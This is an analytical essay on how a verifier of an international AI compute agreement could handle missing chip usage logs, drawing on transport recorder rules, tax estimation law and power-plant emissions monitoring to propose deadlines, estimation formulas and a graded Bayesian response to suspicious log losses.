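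Re-running the declared work is the closest equivalent to an inspector's re-measurement. A verifier could repeat parts of a training run from its transcript, check whether the results match, and estimate how long the full run should have taken. Suppose logs are missing for 2,000 chips over 30 days, and the declared work would have occupied those chips for 20 days. The operator would have explained at most two-thirds of the gap, because the test can't show that the chips did that work during the gap, or what they did for the other ten days.

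A missing usage log is more like a gap in monitoring Iran's centrifuge workshops than a gap in monitoring its uranium stores. With both the log and the workshops, the verifier has lost track of an activity and can't tell from what it can inspect today how much of that activity took place.

Backup monitoring is more important for AI chips than for plutonium because past computation cannot be measured again. The International Atomic Energy Agency installs duplicate monitoring devices even where measuring again would only be difficult. A verifier therefore has reason to want two independent records of every chip, such as the chip's own log and a separate current sensor. If each failed independently on 1% of days, both would be missing on only one day in 10,000. Some accidents would disable both at once, but the most obvious one, a power failure, would also stop the chip from computing.

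The Agency's practice of freezing material also needs to be stricter for chips. A sealed plutonium store can wait weeks for an inspector because the material isn't being used. A chip without a working log can run a lot of computation in that time, so it should stop until the log is restored. Shavit's rule that a chip must wait for the server's acknowledgement would stop it automatically, as long as its firmware was intact.

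Some gaps would remain, and paragraph 19's "reasonable opportunity" to provide reassurance would be of little use to an honest operator with nothing left to measure. The parties to an AI agreement would have to decide in advance which other evidence an operator could use, such as power readings from an independent meter or a successful re-run of the declared work. Otherwise, a single month of hardware failures could leave an honest operator under suspicion permanently.

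## What drivers, fishing fleets and airlines must do when a recorder fails

Trucks, fishing vessels and many aircraft must carry recorders, which sometimes break far from a workshop. Transport regulators have set rules in advance for what an operator must do when a required record stops. These rules usually let work continue for a limited time under certain conditions, which apply whether or not the failure was genuine.

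### Trucks in the EU

A tachograph is a device in a truck or bus that records speed, distance and how long the driver works and rests. Inspectors use these records to enforce limits on driving hours. The EU's rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014), and the law database EUR-Lex (2024) publishes the amended text.

Under Article 37, a company must have an approved workshop repair a broken tachograph "as soon as circumstances permit". If the vehicle cannot return to the company's premises within a week of the breakdown or its discovery, the company must have the repair done on the way. If the company doesn't comply, the authorities can ban the vehicle from the road where national law allows.

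Until the tachograph is repaired, the driver must write down by hand whatever it no longer records properly, and add their name, card or licence number, and signature. The driver must carry these notes for the current day and the previous 56 days. Article 37 does not require anyone to tell the authorities about the fault.

The regulation is stricter about the personal card on which a digital tachograph stores each driver's hours. A driver whose card is lost, stolen or broken may drive without it for 15 days, or longer if the vehicle needs more time to return to base, but must be able to prove that they could not use the card. The driver has seven days to apply for a new card, and the authorities have eight working days to supply it. Eight working days are at least ten calendar days, so a driver who waits a week to apply may reach the 15-day limit before the new card arrives. An AI chip operator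 could have the same problem if it needed the verifier's approval for a repair, so its deadline should pause while it waits for the verifier.

### Truck drivers in the United States

Most American long-distance truck drivers must use an electronic logging device (ELD), which connects to the engine and records driving time automatically. Section 395.34 of the federal transport regulations, published online in the eCFR, covers broken devices.

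A truck driver whose recorder fails must notify the trucking company in writing within 24 hours. The driver must also reconstruct the record for the current day and the previous seven days on paper, unless those records still exist, and keep paper logs until the recorder works again. The company has eight days to repair or replace it. Even if the fault doesn't affect the recorded hours, the driver must report it and the company must repair it, according to guidance from the FMCSA (2022), the federal trucking regulator.

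A company that needs more time must ask the agency within five days of the driver's notice. The request must list the serial number of each device and the date and place of each failure, and describe the company's "good faith effort" to fix the problem. While the company waits for an answer, it counts as compliant if it follows the other rules, so it could gain extra time just by asking.

The devices also detect some of their own gaps. According to *When do ELDs “power data diagnostic events” and “power compliance malfunctions” occur* (2016), a device registers a malfunction if it lacks power for a total of 30 minutes of driving time in 24 hours. If the truck moves when nobody has logged in, the device records the trip under "Unidentified Driver", and the company must assign it to someone or explain it. An AI chip logger could similarly record work that belongs to no declared job and require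 the operator to assign or explain it.

### Fishing vessels

EU fishing vessels at least 12 metres long must carry a tracking device that reports their position to the authorities. These trackers are separate from the collision-avoidance transponders discussed earlier. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1766* (2025) set new rules for failed trackers, which have applied since 10 January 2026.

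Once the captain knows that the tracker has failed, they must report the vessel's position by other means at least every four hours. A captain who doesn't must send the data immediately or return to port. The authorities enter these reports in the same database as the automatic ones but mark them as manual. Once in port, the vessel may not leave until the authorities confirm that the tracker works. They can make an exception if the vessel has to sail to get the tracker repaired, or if the repair is unusually slow.

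The authorities must also alert the captain or the vessel's operator if a vessel sends nothing for 12 hours. If this happens more than three times in a calendar year, they must check the tracker thoroughly and investigate whether anyone has tampered with it. Nobody may remove an installed tracker for repair without the authorities' approval.

The weakness of these rules is that a vessel may report less often when its tracker breaks. Working trackers currently report at least every two hours and will have to report every 30 minutes from July 2027, according to the Irish fisheries regulator, the SFPA. A vessel travelling at 10 knots covers 5 nautical miles in 30 minutes but 40 in the four hours between manual reports, enough to enter and leave a closed area. Unless manual reports also become more frequent, a captain who wanted to do this would then have more reason to fake a fault.

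### Aircraft

American rules are stricter for airlines than for other operators, such as a company that flies its own jet. According to the eCFR's *Flight data recorders and cockpit voice recorders*, a non-airline operator may fly for 15 days with a failed recorder. It must enter the date of the failure in the maintenance records and post a notice where the pilot can see it. It gets another 15 days if a qualified person certifies that the repair needs the extra time. Under the same rule, airlines may fly with a failed recorder only in narrow cases, such as to finish the flight on which it failed or to take the aircraft somewhere that can do the repair.

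In Europe, each aircraft type has a master list of equipment that may be out of order for a time. An airline's own list can be stricter but not looser, according to *Certification Specifications and Guidance Material for Master Minimum Equipment List* (2020) from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. If a required cockpit voice recorder fails, the guidance allows at most eight more flights, all within 72 hours. A short-haul aircraft that makes six flights a day would reach that limit on the second day. Any required flight data recorder must be working.

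EASA defines the "day of discovery" of a fault as the day someone enters it in the aircraft's log. If a repair deadline runs from that day, an operator can postpone the deadline by delaying the entry. This risk is smaller in aviation because recorders serve mainly to explain accidents, and American regulators do not use cockpit voice recordings to impose civil penalties on operators or crews. AI chip logs would exist to catch violations, so chip operators would have more reason to delay recording a fault.

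### The rules compared

| Recorder | Notice | Substitute record | Repair deadline | If the operator does not comply | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU tachograph | None under Article 37 | Signed handwritten notes | As soon as circumstances permit; on the way if the vehicle can't return within a week | Ban on using the vehicle | Officers need reasonable suspicion of fraud to order tests; a driver without a card must prove it was unusable |
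| US driver log | Driver tells company within 24 hours | Paper logs, including the previous seven days | 8 days, unless extended | Driver risks being taken off the road | Company must show good faith to get an extension |
| EU fishing tracker | Authorities alert the vessel after 12 hours of silence | Manual position every 4 hours | Before the vessel next leaves port | Return to port | Authorities confirm the repair and investigate repeated gaps |
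| US aircraft, non-airline | Entry in maintenance records and a notice in the cockpit | None | 15 days, plus 15 if certified | No further flights | A qualified person certifies the need for more time |
| EU cockpit voice recorder | Entry in the aircraft's log | None, but any required data recorder must work | 8 flights and 72 hours | No further flights | Nobody; the limit applies whatever the cause |

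American drivers still using paper logs after eight days risk being placed "out of service", according to a guide by Sharp ELD, which sells logging devices.

Of these rules, only the one for tachograph cards makes the operator prove at the start that the fault was genuine. Under the others, a transport inspector only has to check whether the operator kept the substitute record and met the deadline, and does not have to find intent, as some courts do. An honest operator can usually show that it did both, because it creates the evidence as it complies.

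### Evidence of abuse

European lawmakers clearly expected drivers and companies to cheat. The tachograph regulation bans falsifying or destroying data, and also bans having a device in the vehicle that could do so, even if nobody has used it. EU countries must prohibit the sale and advertising of such devices. A well-known trick is to put a magnet on the sensor at the gearbox, so that the tachograph records rest while the truck is moving. Officers who reasonably suspect fraud can send the truck to a workshop to search for manipulation devices.

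A workshop might help a customer cheat, so the authorities must audit every workshop's procedures at least once every two years and carry out unannounced technical audits at 10% or more of workshops each year. If they chose 10% at random each year, a dishonest workshop would have a 41% chance of at least one surprise audit within five years.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own logging devices. Federal rules let the trucking agency remove a device from the official register, and it has done so repeatedly. A removal shows that a device did not meet the standard, but not that drivers used it to cheat.

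Neither the bans nor the removals show how often people fake a recorder failure. Roadside checks don't show this reliably either, because officers tend to stop vehicles they already suspect and can miss well-hidden manipulation. To find out how often operators fake logger faults, a verifier would have to inspect a random sample of failed loggers.

Genuine faults can be very common. The FAA's *Flight Recorders and Cockpit Voice Recorders* describes a review of American accident and incident files from January 1983 to February 1986. In 37 cases, or 48%, at least one of the recorder's measurements had been faulty beforehand. The review attributed the faults to an old design that recorded on metal foil.

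### Draft duties for a failed chip logger

A dead chip can't do unlogged work, so these duties concern chips that still run after their loggers have failed. Letting such a chip keep running is harder to justify than letting a truck finish its journey, because stopping a chip endangers nobody. If one logger fails, the operator can usually replace the chip with a spare, as it would after any other fault.

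A firmware bug or a failure of the verifier's server that stops thousands of loggers at once is harder to handle. Shutting down 100,000 H100s would cost about $7 million a day at the rental price quoted earlier, so the draft below allows some unlogged work. If the logging system normally stops a chip when the verifier's server doesn't respond, the verifier would have to issue a temporary permit for the chip to continue. All the numbers in the draft are suggestions.

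| Duty | Draft rule for AI chips | Nearest transport rule |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The operator reports a fault within 4 hours of the first missed signed message | US driver's 24-hour notice |
| Substitute record | The host reports the chip's job and power use every hour, and saves one shard a day at a moment the verifier picks | Paper logs and manual positions |
| Independent check | A separate sensor on the chip's power supply must be working | EU cockpit voice recorder |
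| Repair | Within 72 hours, by a technician the verifier has approved; otherwise the chip stops | EU tachograph workshops |
| New work | The chip may finish its current job within the 72 hours, but may not start another until the verifier confirms the repair | Fishing vessels in port |
| Cap | Unlogged work in a year may not exceed 5% of the legal limit on a training run | Eight flights without a voice recorder |
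| Repeated faults | The verifier inspects a chip with more than three gaps in a year | Fishing trackers |

The 72 hours should run from the last valid signed message, not from the operator's report, so that reporting late gains no time. The verifier should have to approve any extension before the deadline passes. The operator would also have to reconstruct the chip's work since its last snapshot, on average about ten days' worth at Shavit's logging rate.

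The substitute record is weaker than a real log because the operator controls the host and could save a harmless shard instead of the real one. The draft therefore specifies daily snapshots instead of one every ten days, and a separate sensor for electrical current. The sensor could show that the chip was training, but not which model it was training. The verifier should mark these records as substitutes, as fisheries authorities do with manual positions.

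Unlogged chips do little harm in a job whose other chips still keep logs. They are dangerous when a large group of them works together, and the cap limits what such a group can do. An operator that trained a model right up to the legal limit on logged chips could exceed that limit by at most 5% with unlogged ones.

The cap gives an honest operator more freedom when the limit is higher. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations, a 5% cap allows about 145,000 chip-days on H100s running at 40% of peak speed, so a fleet of 100,000 could run entirely without logs for 35 hours a year. With a limit of 10²⁴, the cap would allow about 1,450 chip-days, which the same fleet would use up in 21 minutes. Ordinary faults could exceed that. If 1,000 loggers failed in a year and each affected chip ran for two more days, the total would be 2,000 chip-days. Under the lower limit, the operator would have to stop most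 chips as soon as their loggers failed.

The cap also has to cover all the operators in a country together. If 20 operators each had an allowance of 5% of the legal limit, a government could combine the allowances into an unlogged run as large as the limit.

An honest operator would rarely trigger the rule on repeated faults if faults were independent. Suppose each logger has a gap once every ten years on average. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, about one chip every two and a half years would have more than three gaps in a year. Real faults cluster, so more chips than this would exceed three. A cheating operator could avoid the rule by spreading gaps over many chips, but each gap would still count towards the cap.

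The operator should have to show that it reported the fault, kept the substitute record and stopped the chip on time. If it couldn't, the verifier could penalise it without proving what the chip had computed. The verifier would still need evidence to accuse the operator of tampering. If the operator kept no substitute record, the verifier could also fill the gap in the account of its computing with a deliberately high estimate, as American regulators do when a power plant's emissions monitor fails.

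## Estimating what the missing records would have shown

Tax authorities and pollution regulators often deal with missing records, so they have standard ways of estimating what the records would have shown. They can usually make the estimate without finding out why a record is missing. For example, a shopkeeper can receive a tax bill for an estimated amount whether the accounts burned by accident or were burned on purpose. Unlike an adverse inference, which settles a disputed fact, an estimate gives the authority an amount it can tax or count against a limit.

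### Tax assessed to the best of judgment

Britain has a similar rule for value added tax (VAT), a sales tax that businesses collect for the government. Under section 73 of the Value Added Tax Act 1994, the tax authority may assess the VAT due "to the best of their judgment" if a business fails to file returns or keep the documents needed to check them, or if its returns appear incomplete or wrong.

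The leading interpretation comes from *Van Boeckel* (1980), a case about a pub. Tax officers had studied five weeks of trade and applied the results to a much longer period, and the judge, Woolf, allowed it. The England and Wales Court of Appeal's *Rahman v Commissioners of Customs and Excise* (2002) quotes his test. Officers must act honestly, have some material to work from, consider fairly whatever the taxpayer gives them, and reach a figure that is reasonable and not arbitrary. They may not pick a figure they think is more than could possibly be due and leave the taxpayer to argue it down. But they needn't investigate exhaustively, because usually only the taxpayer has the information.

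In the staff manual of HMRC, the tax authority, *VAEC1420* says that the arithmetic must be sound and any sample must be representative. Where a business has poor records, *VAEC1450* allows estimates at the higher end of the range, provided they don't exceed what could reasonably be payable.

A small shop shows how such an estimate works. The shop has no till records for a year, but its suppliers' invoices show that it bought goods for £105,000 before VAT. Its stock grew by £5,000, so the goods it sold had cost £100,000. A sample of prices gives an average mark-up of 40%. Not everything sells at full price, and Tax Adviser's *Investigating underpaid VAT* mentions staff discounts, waste and out-of-date stock as common reasons. If the officer allows 5% for these, the estimated sales are

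$$£100{,}000 \times 1.40 \times 0.95 = £133{,}000.$$

The shop declared £110,000, so £23,000 of sales are missing. At a VAT rate of 20%, it owes another £4,600.

If the shopkeeper then proves that the average mark-up was only 30%, the estimated sales fall to £123,500 and the bill to £2,700. A 7% cut in the sales estimate reduces the bill by 41%, because the bill depends on the difference between two much larger numbers.

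The same thing happened in the 2002 case, about Mohamed Rahman's restaurant in Evesham. The officers had only a few hours to check his returns because he was about to sell the business. They estimated drink sales of £23,410 from his purchases. Drinks made up 14% of sales in six weeks of meal bills, so they concluded that he had sold £167,214 of food and drink in a year, which implied a VAT shortfall of £9,897. But they had counted some purchases twice, once from the invoice and once from the delivery note. Correcting their mistakes lowered the sales estimate by 19% and the shortfall by 58%, to £4,203.

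The court upheld the assessment at the lower amount because the mistakes were consistent with an honest attempt to get it right. It also advised tribunals to spend less time on whether officers had used their best judgment and more on how much tax was due.

The taxpayer has to prove that the assessment is wrong. This remains true even if the tax authority alleges fraud, because taxpayers normally have the information about their own affairs, as Sir Launcelot Henderson explained in *The Commissioners for HMRC v Sintra Global, Inc & Anor* (2025), an England and Wales Court of Appeal case about alcohol allegedly smuggled into the UK. To impose a penalty as well, the authority must prove the extra conditions for it, such as that a failure was deliberate. An AI agreement could separate counting unlogged work from punishing concealment in the same way.

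A right to challenge an estimate can be hard to use. Before Sintra Global could appeal against its VAT assessment of about £8.9 million, it had to deposit the disputed tax or show that the deposit would cause hardship. It failed to show hardship, so no tribunal heard that appeal.

India has had a similar power, called best-judgment assessment, for decades. It is now in section 271 of the new income tax law, which came into force on 1 April 2026 (Central Board of Direct Taxes, *Income-tax Act, 2025 comes into force from 1st April, 2026*, 2026). Wadhwa (2026) matches that section to section 144 of the old act. If a taxpayer fails to file a return or to comply with certain notices and directions, the officer must make an assessment (Income Tax Department, *Best judgment assessment*, 2026), whereas a British officer may choose not to. The officer must consider all the relevant material gathered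 and give the taxpayer a chance to be heard, normally by sending a notice asking why the assessment should not go ahead, unless the officer has already sent a particular kind of earlier notice.

### Income worked out from wealth

American investigators can reconstruct income without knowing what a business bought or sold. With the *bank-deposits method*, they add up the money paid into a person's accounts, subtract transfers between accounts and untaxed receipts such as loans and gifts, and add any income that the person spent in cash. With the *net-worth method*, they use

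$$\text{income} = \text{rise in net worth} + \text{personal spending} - \text{untaxed receipts}.$$

The Supreme Court approved the net-worth method in *Holland v. United States* (1954), but warned that it was "fraught with danger for the innocent". According to the judgment, reproduced on FindLaw, Marion Holland and his wife ran a hotel, bar and restaurant. Their net worth rose by about $32,000 in 1948, but they reported less than a third of that as income. They said the money came from $113,000 in cash they had kept in a canvas bag, a suitcase and a metal box, most of it since before 1933.

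The government had no direct evidence against this story, but it showed that the couple had lived for years as if they had no such savings, and had lost their furniture over an unpaid balance of $92.20. The jury convicted them, and the court upheld the verdict.

The court required a reasonably certain figure for starting net worth, because any asset left out would later look like income. The government also had to show a likely taxable source for the increase and follow up any of the taxpayer's explanations that it could reasonably check. If the government ignored such an explanation, the trial judge could treat the explanation as true. The prosecution still had to prove the crime, including willfulness, beyond a reasonable doubt. The court noted that in civil tax cases, by contrast, the tax authority's figure stands unless the taxpayer disproves it.

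For AI chips, the equivalent of opening net worth is a reliable count of working chips at the start of the gap. If the operator says a broken cooling pump kept half of them idle, the verifier should check the pump before counting those chips as busy.

### When the taxpayer does the estimating

George M. Cohan, a Broadway performer and producer, spent heavily on travel and entertainment in the early 1920s but kept no record of his spending. The tax authority refused to let him deduct any of it. In *Cohan v. Commissioner* (1930), the Second Circuit ruled that denying the whole deduction was wrong because he had clearly spent something. The tax board had to estimate the amount, though it could "bear heavily" on Cohan for the uncertainty he had caused.

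The *Cohan rule* lets a taxpayer benefit from an estimate. Later courts required some evidence for the estimate, and in 1962 Congress ended the rule for travel, entertainment and gifts, requiring proper records instead.

A chip operator could make a similar claim. If it lost the logs of chips that served a finished model to customers, it might use the customers' bills to estimate how much of the missing work was legitimate. The verifier could accept a cautious estimate for ordinary work but insist on logs for large training runs, just as Congress singled out the expenses it thought most open to abuse.

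### Harsher estimates for less reliable monitors

Tax officers have some freedom in choosing an estimate, but American power plants must follow a formula. Most plants that burn fossil fuels have to measure their emissions continuously. Part 75 of the federal environmental regulations specifies what they report when a monitor gives no valid reading.

The formula depends on the length of the gap and on the monitor's *availability*, the percentage of operating hours with valid data. A plant recalculates this figure every hour, normally over its previous 8,760 hours of operation, according to the eCFR's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures*. Readings from a certified backup monitor count, so a plant can install one to keep its availability high.

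The eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* sets the bands. The table applies the sulphur dioxide bands to an invented plant. Its monitor read 200 parts per million (ppm) just before the gap and 240 just after. Over the last 720 hours of valid data, 90% of readings were at or below 300 ppm, 95% were at or below 340, and the highest was 420. The plant could emit at most 1,000 ppm.

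| Availability | Rule | 6-hour gap | 36-hour gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours, the average of the readings before and after; beyond that, the 90th percentile if higher | 220 ppm | 300 ppm |
| 90% to under 95% | Up to 8 hours, the same average; beyond that, the 95th percentile if higher | 220 ppm | 340 ppm |
| 80% to under 90% | Highest recent reading | 420 ppm | 420 ppm |
| Under 80% | Maximum potential concentration | 1,000 ppm | 1,000 ppm |

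For the same 36-hour gap, a plant in the bottom band would report more than three times the concentration of one in the top band. Plants can sometimes use a lower figure if they prove that their pollution controls were working during the gap.

High estimates cost plants money because regulators use the data in cap-and-trade programmes, where plants need an allowance for each ton they emit. In a review of 3,963 generating units, EPA (2021) found that only 0.6% of operating hours from 2015 to 2019 had missing or invalid data. About 42% of the substituted hours used the formulas most likely to overstate emissions, so plants with gaps do face the penalty. EPA did not compare these plants with others under a milder rule. The Jersey City air monitor described earlier had a milder rule and far more gaps, but its equipment is different.

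The formula is weakest for short gaps at plants with good records. Tampering is illegal, but under the formula alone, a plant that expected six hours of very high emissions could gain by switching off its monitor and reporting the average of the ordinary hours on either side. It could miss 438 hours a year this way and stay in the top band.

A formula that ignores the cause of a gap also needs exceptions for emergencies. In 2020, Covid restrictions kept testing crews out of some plants, and a missed test would have invalidated good readings. EPA's *Frequent Questions About Quality-Assurance Requirements During the COVID-19 National Emergency* describes a temporary rule that let plants keep using those readings if they reported the missed test. Plants with broken monitors still had to use substitute data. An AI agreement would need a similar exception for gaps that the verifier causes, such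 as when its server fails.

### Sixty chips without logs for 90 days

Suppose 60 H100s were able to run for 90 days but left no logs. The highest estimate assumes that they worked at their full speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second the whole time:

$$60 \times 90 \times 86{,}400 \times 10^{15} \approx 4.7\times10^{23}\text{ operations}.$$

An H100 is about twice as fast when it calculates with less precise 8-bit numbers. If the agreement counts those operations like any others, the upper bound is 9.3 × 10²³.

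Counting the missing period as full use means that an operator can never gain computing allowance by losing its logs. But no training run keeps chips at full speed for 90 days, so the estimate would be too high for every operator, including the dishonest ones. Woolf's test would probably rule out such a figure in a tax case. Part 75 does allow it for plants with the least reliable monitors, and the operators of those plants know the formula in advance.

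Baker and colleagues discuss this problem for checks on total computing. Assuming a high speed leaves no room for hidden work, but an honest operator with less efficient software may be unable to account for all the computation its chips supposedly did. They suggest assuming the best speed achievable in practice, and perhaps helping the operator reach it. They note that training commonly achieves around 50% of the theoretical maximum. At that speed, the 60 chips would have performed 2.3 × 10²³ operations.

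Energy readings can lower the estimate further. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 60 of them at full power would use about 90,700 kilowatt-hours in 90 days. If a trusted meter on the chips recorded 54,000, or 60% of that, a first estimate of the upper bound is 60% of 4.7 × 10²³, or 2.8 × 10²³. However, a chip that runs more slowly can do more work per unit of energy. If the best setting were 30% more efficient than full power, the upper bound would rise to 3.6 × 10²³.

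These differences can determine whether an operator has broken a limit. Suppose an agreement caps an operator's total computing at 10²⁴ operations a year, and the operator's other chips have logged 7 × 10²³.

| Estimate for the 60 chips | Operations | Operator's total | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed throughout | 4.7 × 10²³ | 1.17 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Energy reading, most efficient setting | 3.6 × 10²³ | 1.06 × 10²⁴ | No |
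| Energy reading, full-power efficiency | 2.8 × 10²³ | 0.98 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| 50% of full speed throughout | 2.3 × 10²³ | 0.93 × 10²⁴ | Yes |

The parties should therefore agree on an estimation method before any logs go missing. A reasonable default is to assume the chips ran at full speed unless the operator proves a lower figure. An operator with a trusted meter could often prove this, which would give operators a reason to install one.

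The parties could also use availability bands, but with higher thresholds than those for power plants. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, 5% of a year's chip-hours equals 5,000 chips running all year, more than the 4,030 in Shavit's example of a hidden run. If each logger failed once in ten years and took three days to repair, an honest operator would still have logs for 99.9% of chip-hours. The verifier could count unlogged hours as running at 50% of full speed for operators that reach 99.9%, at 75% for those between 99% and 99.9%, and at full speed for those below 99%. It shouldn't fill a gap with the average usage from before and after it, because an operator could leave its chips idle at both ends and train a model in between.

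The 15 failed chips from the earlier example that nobody could find would also count as working, and would add another 4.7 × 10²³ operations if they stayed missing for a year.

### What a quantity cannot settle

If an agreement limits an operator's total computing, the verifier can estimate how much computing the missing records covered and add that to the logged amount, without knowing what the chips were doing. Similarly, a regulator counting emissions under a cap only needs to know how many tons a plant emitted.

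Estimates are much less useful for enforcing a ban on a particular kind of training, such as training a model to design pathogens. The 60 chips could have performed the same number of operations while forecasting the weather, answering customers' questions or training the banned model. A small banned run would also fit easily into the gap. At 40% of full speed, the chips could complete 10²¹ operations, enough to adapt some existing models to a new purpose, in about 12 hours. Even if a power meter showed that the chips had been idle for 89 of the 90 days, they would still have had time for such a run.

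The upper bound can still rule out a large violation. Even with 8-bit numbers, the 60 chips could not have completed a run of 10²⁴ operations by themselves in 90 days. If the agreement bans only runs of at least that size, the verifier just has to check whether the chips were part of a larger group.

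## A worked case from shortfall to finding

Suppose an operator with 100,000 chips is expected to lose about 200 logs this quarter but reports 260 missing. Sixty of the missing logs come from one hall of 2,000 chips, and all 60 disappeared in the same week. The operator blames a power surge. It still has 40 of the 60 boards, but it sent the other 20 to a recycler before the ten-day hold ended.

### Updating the odds

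Before looking at this evidence, the verifier puts the probability of concealment at 1%. It then gives each fact a likelihood ratio. The ratios here are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often honest or dishonest operators produce such evidence.

The count gets a ratio of only 1.5, because failure rates vary enough that an honest operator could easily lose 260 logs. The cluster gets 10, which would be right if 5% of honest operators and 50% of concealing ones had a cluster like this in a given quarter. The discarded boards get 5, which would be right if 10% of honest operators and 50% of concealing ones broke the hold after such a loss.

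| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of concealment | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 260 missing logs instead of 200 | 1.5 | 1.5 to 99 | 1.5% |
| 60 from one hall in one week | 10 | 15 to 99 | 13% |
| 20 boards not kept | 5 | 75 to 99 | 43% |
| Laboratory finds declared work | 0.1 | 7.5 to 99 | 7% |

None of the first three facts alone would have raised the probability above 10%. *A defense of Columbo* (2010) makes the general point that a single likelihood ratio of about 10 is not strong evidence. Several independent ratios of that size can be, although a low enough prior can still outweigh them.

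The last row assumes that a laboratory recovers the logs from 36 of the 40 remaining boards, and that all 36 match work the operator had declared. This result would be almost impossible if a hidden job had used all 60 chips. But the operator chose which 20 boards to discard, and a job run only on those chips would have left no trace on the other 40. The ratio of 0.1 assumes that one concealing operator in ten would have confined the job to the boards it discarded. If an outsider had picked the 20 boards, the ratio could be much lower.

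The laboratory should not know which boards came from the suspicious hall. When a nurse or doctor is suspected of poisoning patients, Green and colleagues similarly recommend that toxicologists not know which patients the suspect could reach. If they do know, the suspicion may influence the test result, and a court that weighs both will count the suspicion twice. The verifier could mix the 40 boards with failed boards from other halls before sending them.

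### When the evidence overlaps

The count and the cluster largely reflect the same loss, so the first table is wrong to treat the three facts as independent. Outside the hall, the operator lost 200 logs when about 196 were expected, so almost all of the excess comes from the 60 logs lost in the hall. Leaving out the ratio for the count lowers the probability before the laboratory's result from 43% to 34%.

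The cluster and the discarded boards may also overlap as evidence, because staff dealing with 60 dead boards in a week may be more likely than usual to break the hold by mistake. If that lowers the ratio for the discarded boards from 5 to 2, the probability falls to 17%.

Dependence can also make evidence stronger. An honest operator that lost 60 boards to a surge would probably want to keep them for an insurance claim, so discarding 20 of them might be more suspicious than discarding 20 ordinary failures. If the ratio for the discarded boards is 10, the probability is 50%. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) gives a DNA example in which multiplying the ratios for separate markers gave 163, but the exact ratio was 302.

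The table shows the probability of concealment before and after the laboratory's result, for three priors.

| Treatment of the evidence | Prior 0.1% | Prior 1% | Prior 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three facts independent | 7%, then 0.7% | 43%, then 7% | 89%, then 45% |
| Count left out | 5%, then 0.5% | 34%, then 5% | 85%, then 36% |
| Count left out, discarded boards 2 | 2%, then 0.2% | 17%, then 2% | 69%, then 18% |
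| Count left out, discarded boards 10 | 9%, then 1% | 50%, then 9% | 92%, then 53% |

A formula quoted in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) shows how quickly overlap can weaken evidence. If $k$ reports have normally distributed errors with the same variance and a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, they are worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent reports. Three reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.5. If the three facts about the operator behaved like such reports, their combined ratio would be the square root of 75, or 8.7, and the probability would be 8%.

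Facts about chips don't fit that model neatly. A better method is to estimate, under each explanation, how probable each fact is given the ones before it. According to *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017), some forensic scientists use Bayesian networks for complicated cases. These are diagrams of how the pieces of evidence depend on each other.

The prior matters even more than the overlap, and it should depend on what the operator could have hidden. Losing 60 logs would not hide a run of 10²⁶ operations, which needs thousands of chips. If 10²⁶ is the only limit in the agreement, the prior should be far below 1%, but if the agreement bans a kind of training that needs only a few dozen chips, 1% may be too low.

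### A graded rule

The parties should decide what follows from a shortfall before one occurs. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes similar advice from Zhao and colleagues for checking claims about AI agents. They recommend fixing in advance which records would settle a claim, who writes them, and how to decide. The evidence may then support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable. Many cases of missing logs will be undecidable, so the rule needs an outcome besides acquittal and conviction.

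Baker and colleagues list five responses to ambiguous findings, in order of increasing severity: requests for clarification, focused investigation, more intrusive verification, precautionary pauses and partial penalties. The draft below assigns these responses according to how serious the loss of logs is.

| Grade | Trigger | Who must prove what | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained loss | Independent records confirm the operator's explanation | Operator proves the cause and accounts for the part | Clarification, after which the verifier closes the case |
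| Unexplained loss within the baseline | No confirmed cause, but the fleet and every hall are below their thresholds | Operator accounts for the part; nobody has to prove the cause | Clarification; the estimated computing counts towards the operator's limit |
| Excess loss | The fleet or a hall passes its threshold | Verifier proves the excess, and would still have to prove concealment | Focused investigation, plus the estimate |
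| Excess loss with a suspicious pattern or broken custody | The excess fits a pattern named in advance, or parts left custody early | Verifier proves the excess and the pattern or breach; operator must then prove honest loss | More intrusive checks; a pause if a forbidden run may be under way; partial penalties if the operator fails to prove honest loss |
| Proven destruction | Evidence that the operator destroyed logs on purpose | Verifier proves intent | Full penalty, close to the one for the violation that the logs might have shown |

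A request for clarification needs a deadline. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would give a state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain. Five days should be enough for the operator to say which circuits the surge hit and produce its repair tickets. Baker and colleagues cite arms-control research that recommends a permanent commission of experts to settle such questions.

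In a focused investigation, the verifier applies its usual methods more intensively, for example by inspecting more of the hall's chips and interviewing more of its staff. Baker and colleagues point out that the burden of such an investigation gives operators a reason to avoid ambiguous losses. Finding nothing where a hidden run should have left traces is evidence of innocence. Green and colleagues make the same point about murder investigations that find no motive or altered records.

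More intrusive checks put trade secrets at risk. A compliance test that normally returns only "yes" or "no" could return more detail, or more people could examine the declared work, starting with the operator's own employees. As a last step, the verifier could read the operator's code.

Baker and colleagues reserve pauses for extreme cases. At the rental price quoted earlier, pausing the hall would cost about $142,000 a day. A pause can stop a run in progress on those chips, but it does nothing about a finished model. The draft treaty goes further and requires operators to switch off any AI hardware that the verifier cannot check well enough.

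A partial penalty is either part of the full penalty or the full penalty imposed with some probability. It prevents an operator from building one large violation out of many small, ambiguous ones.

The operator with 260 missing logs starts in the fourth grade. Its fleet total may be ordinary, but the hall lost 60 logs when about four were expected, and 20 boards left custody early. After the laboratory's work, 24 of the hall's 60 logs are still missing, and 224 are missing across the fleet. With the 1% prior, the probability of honest loss is 93%, so the verifier should not find concealment. It can still penalise the operator for breaking the hold. If it last read the 24 chips 90 days ago, it can also add up to 1.9 × 10²³ operations to the operator's account.

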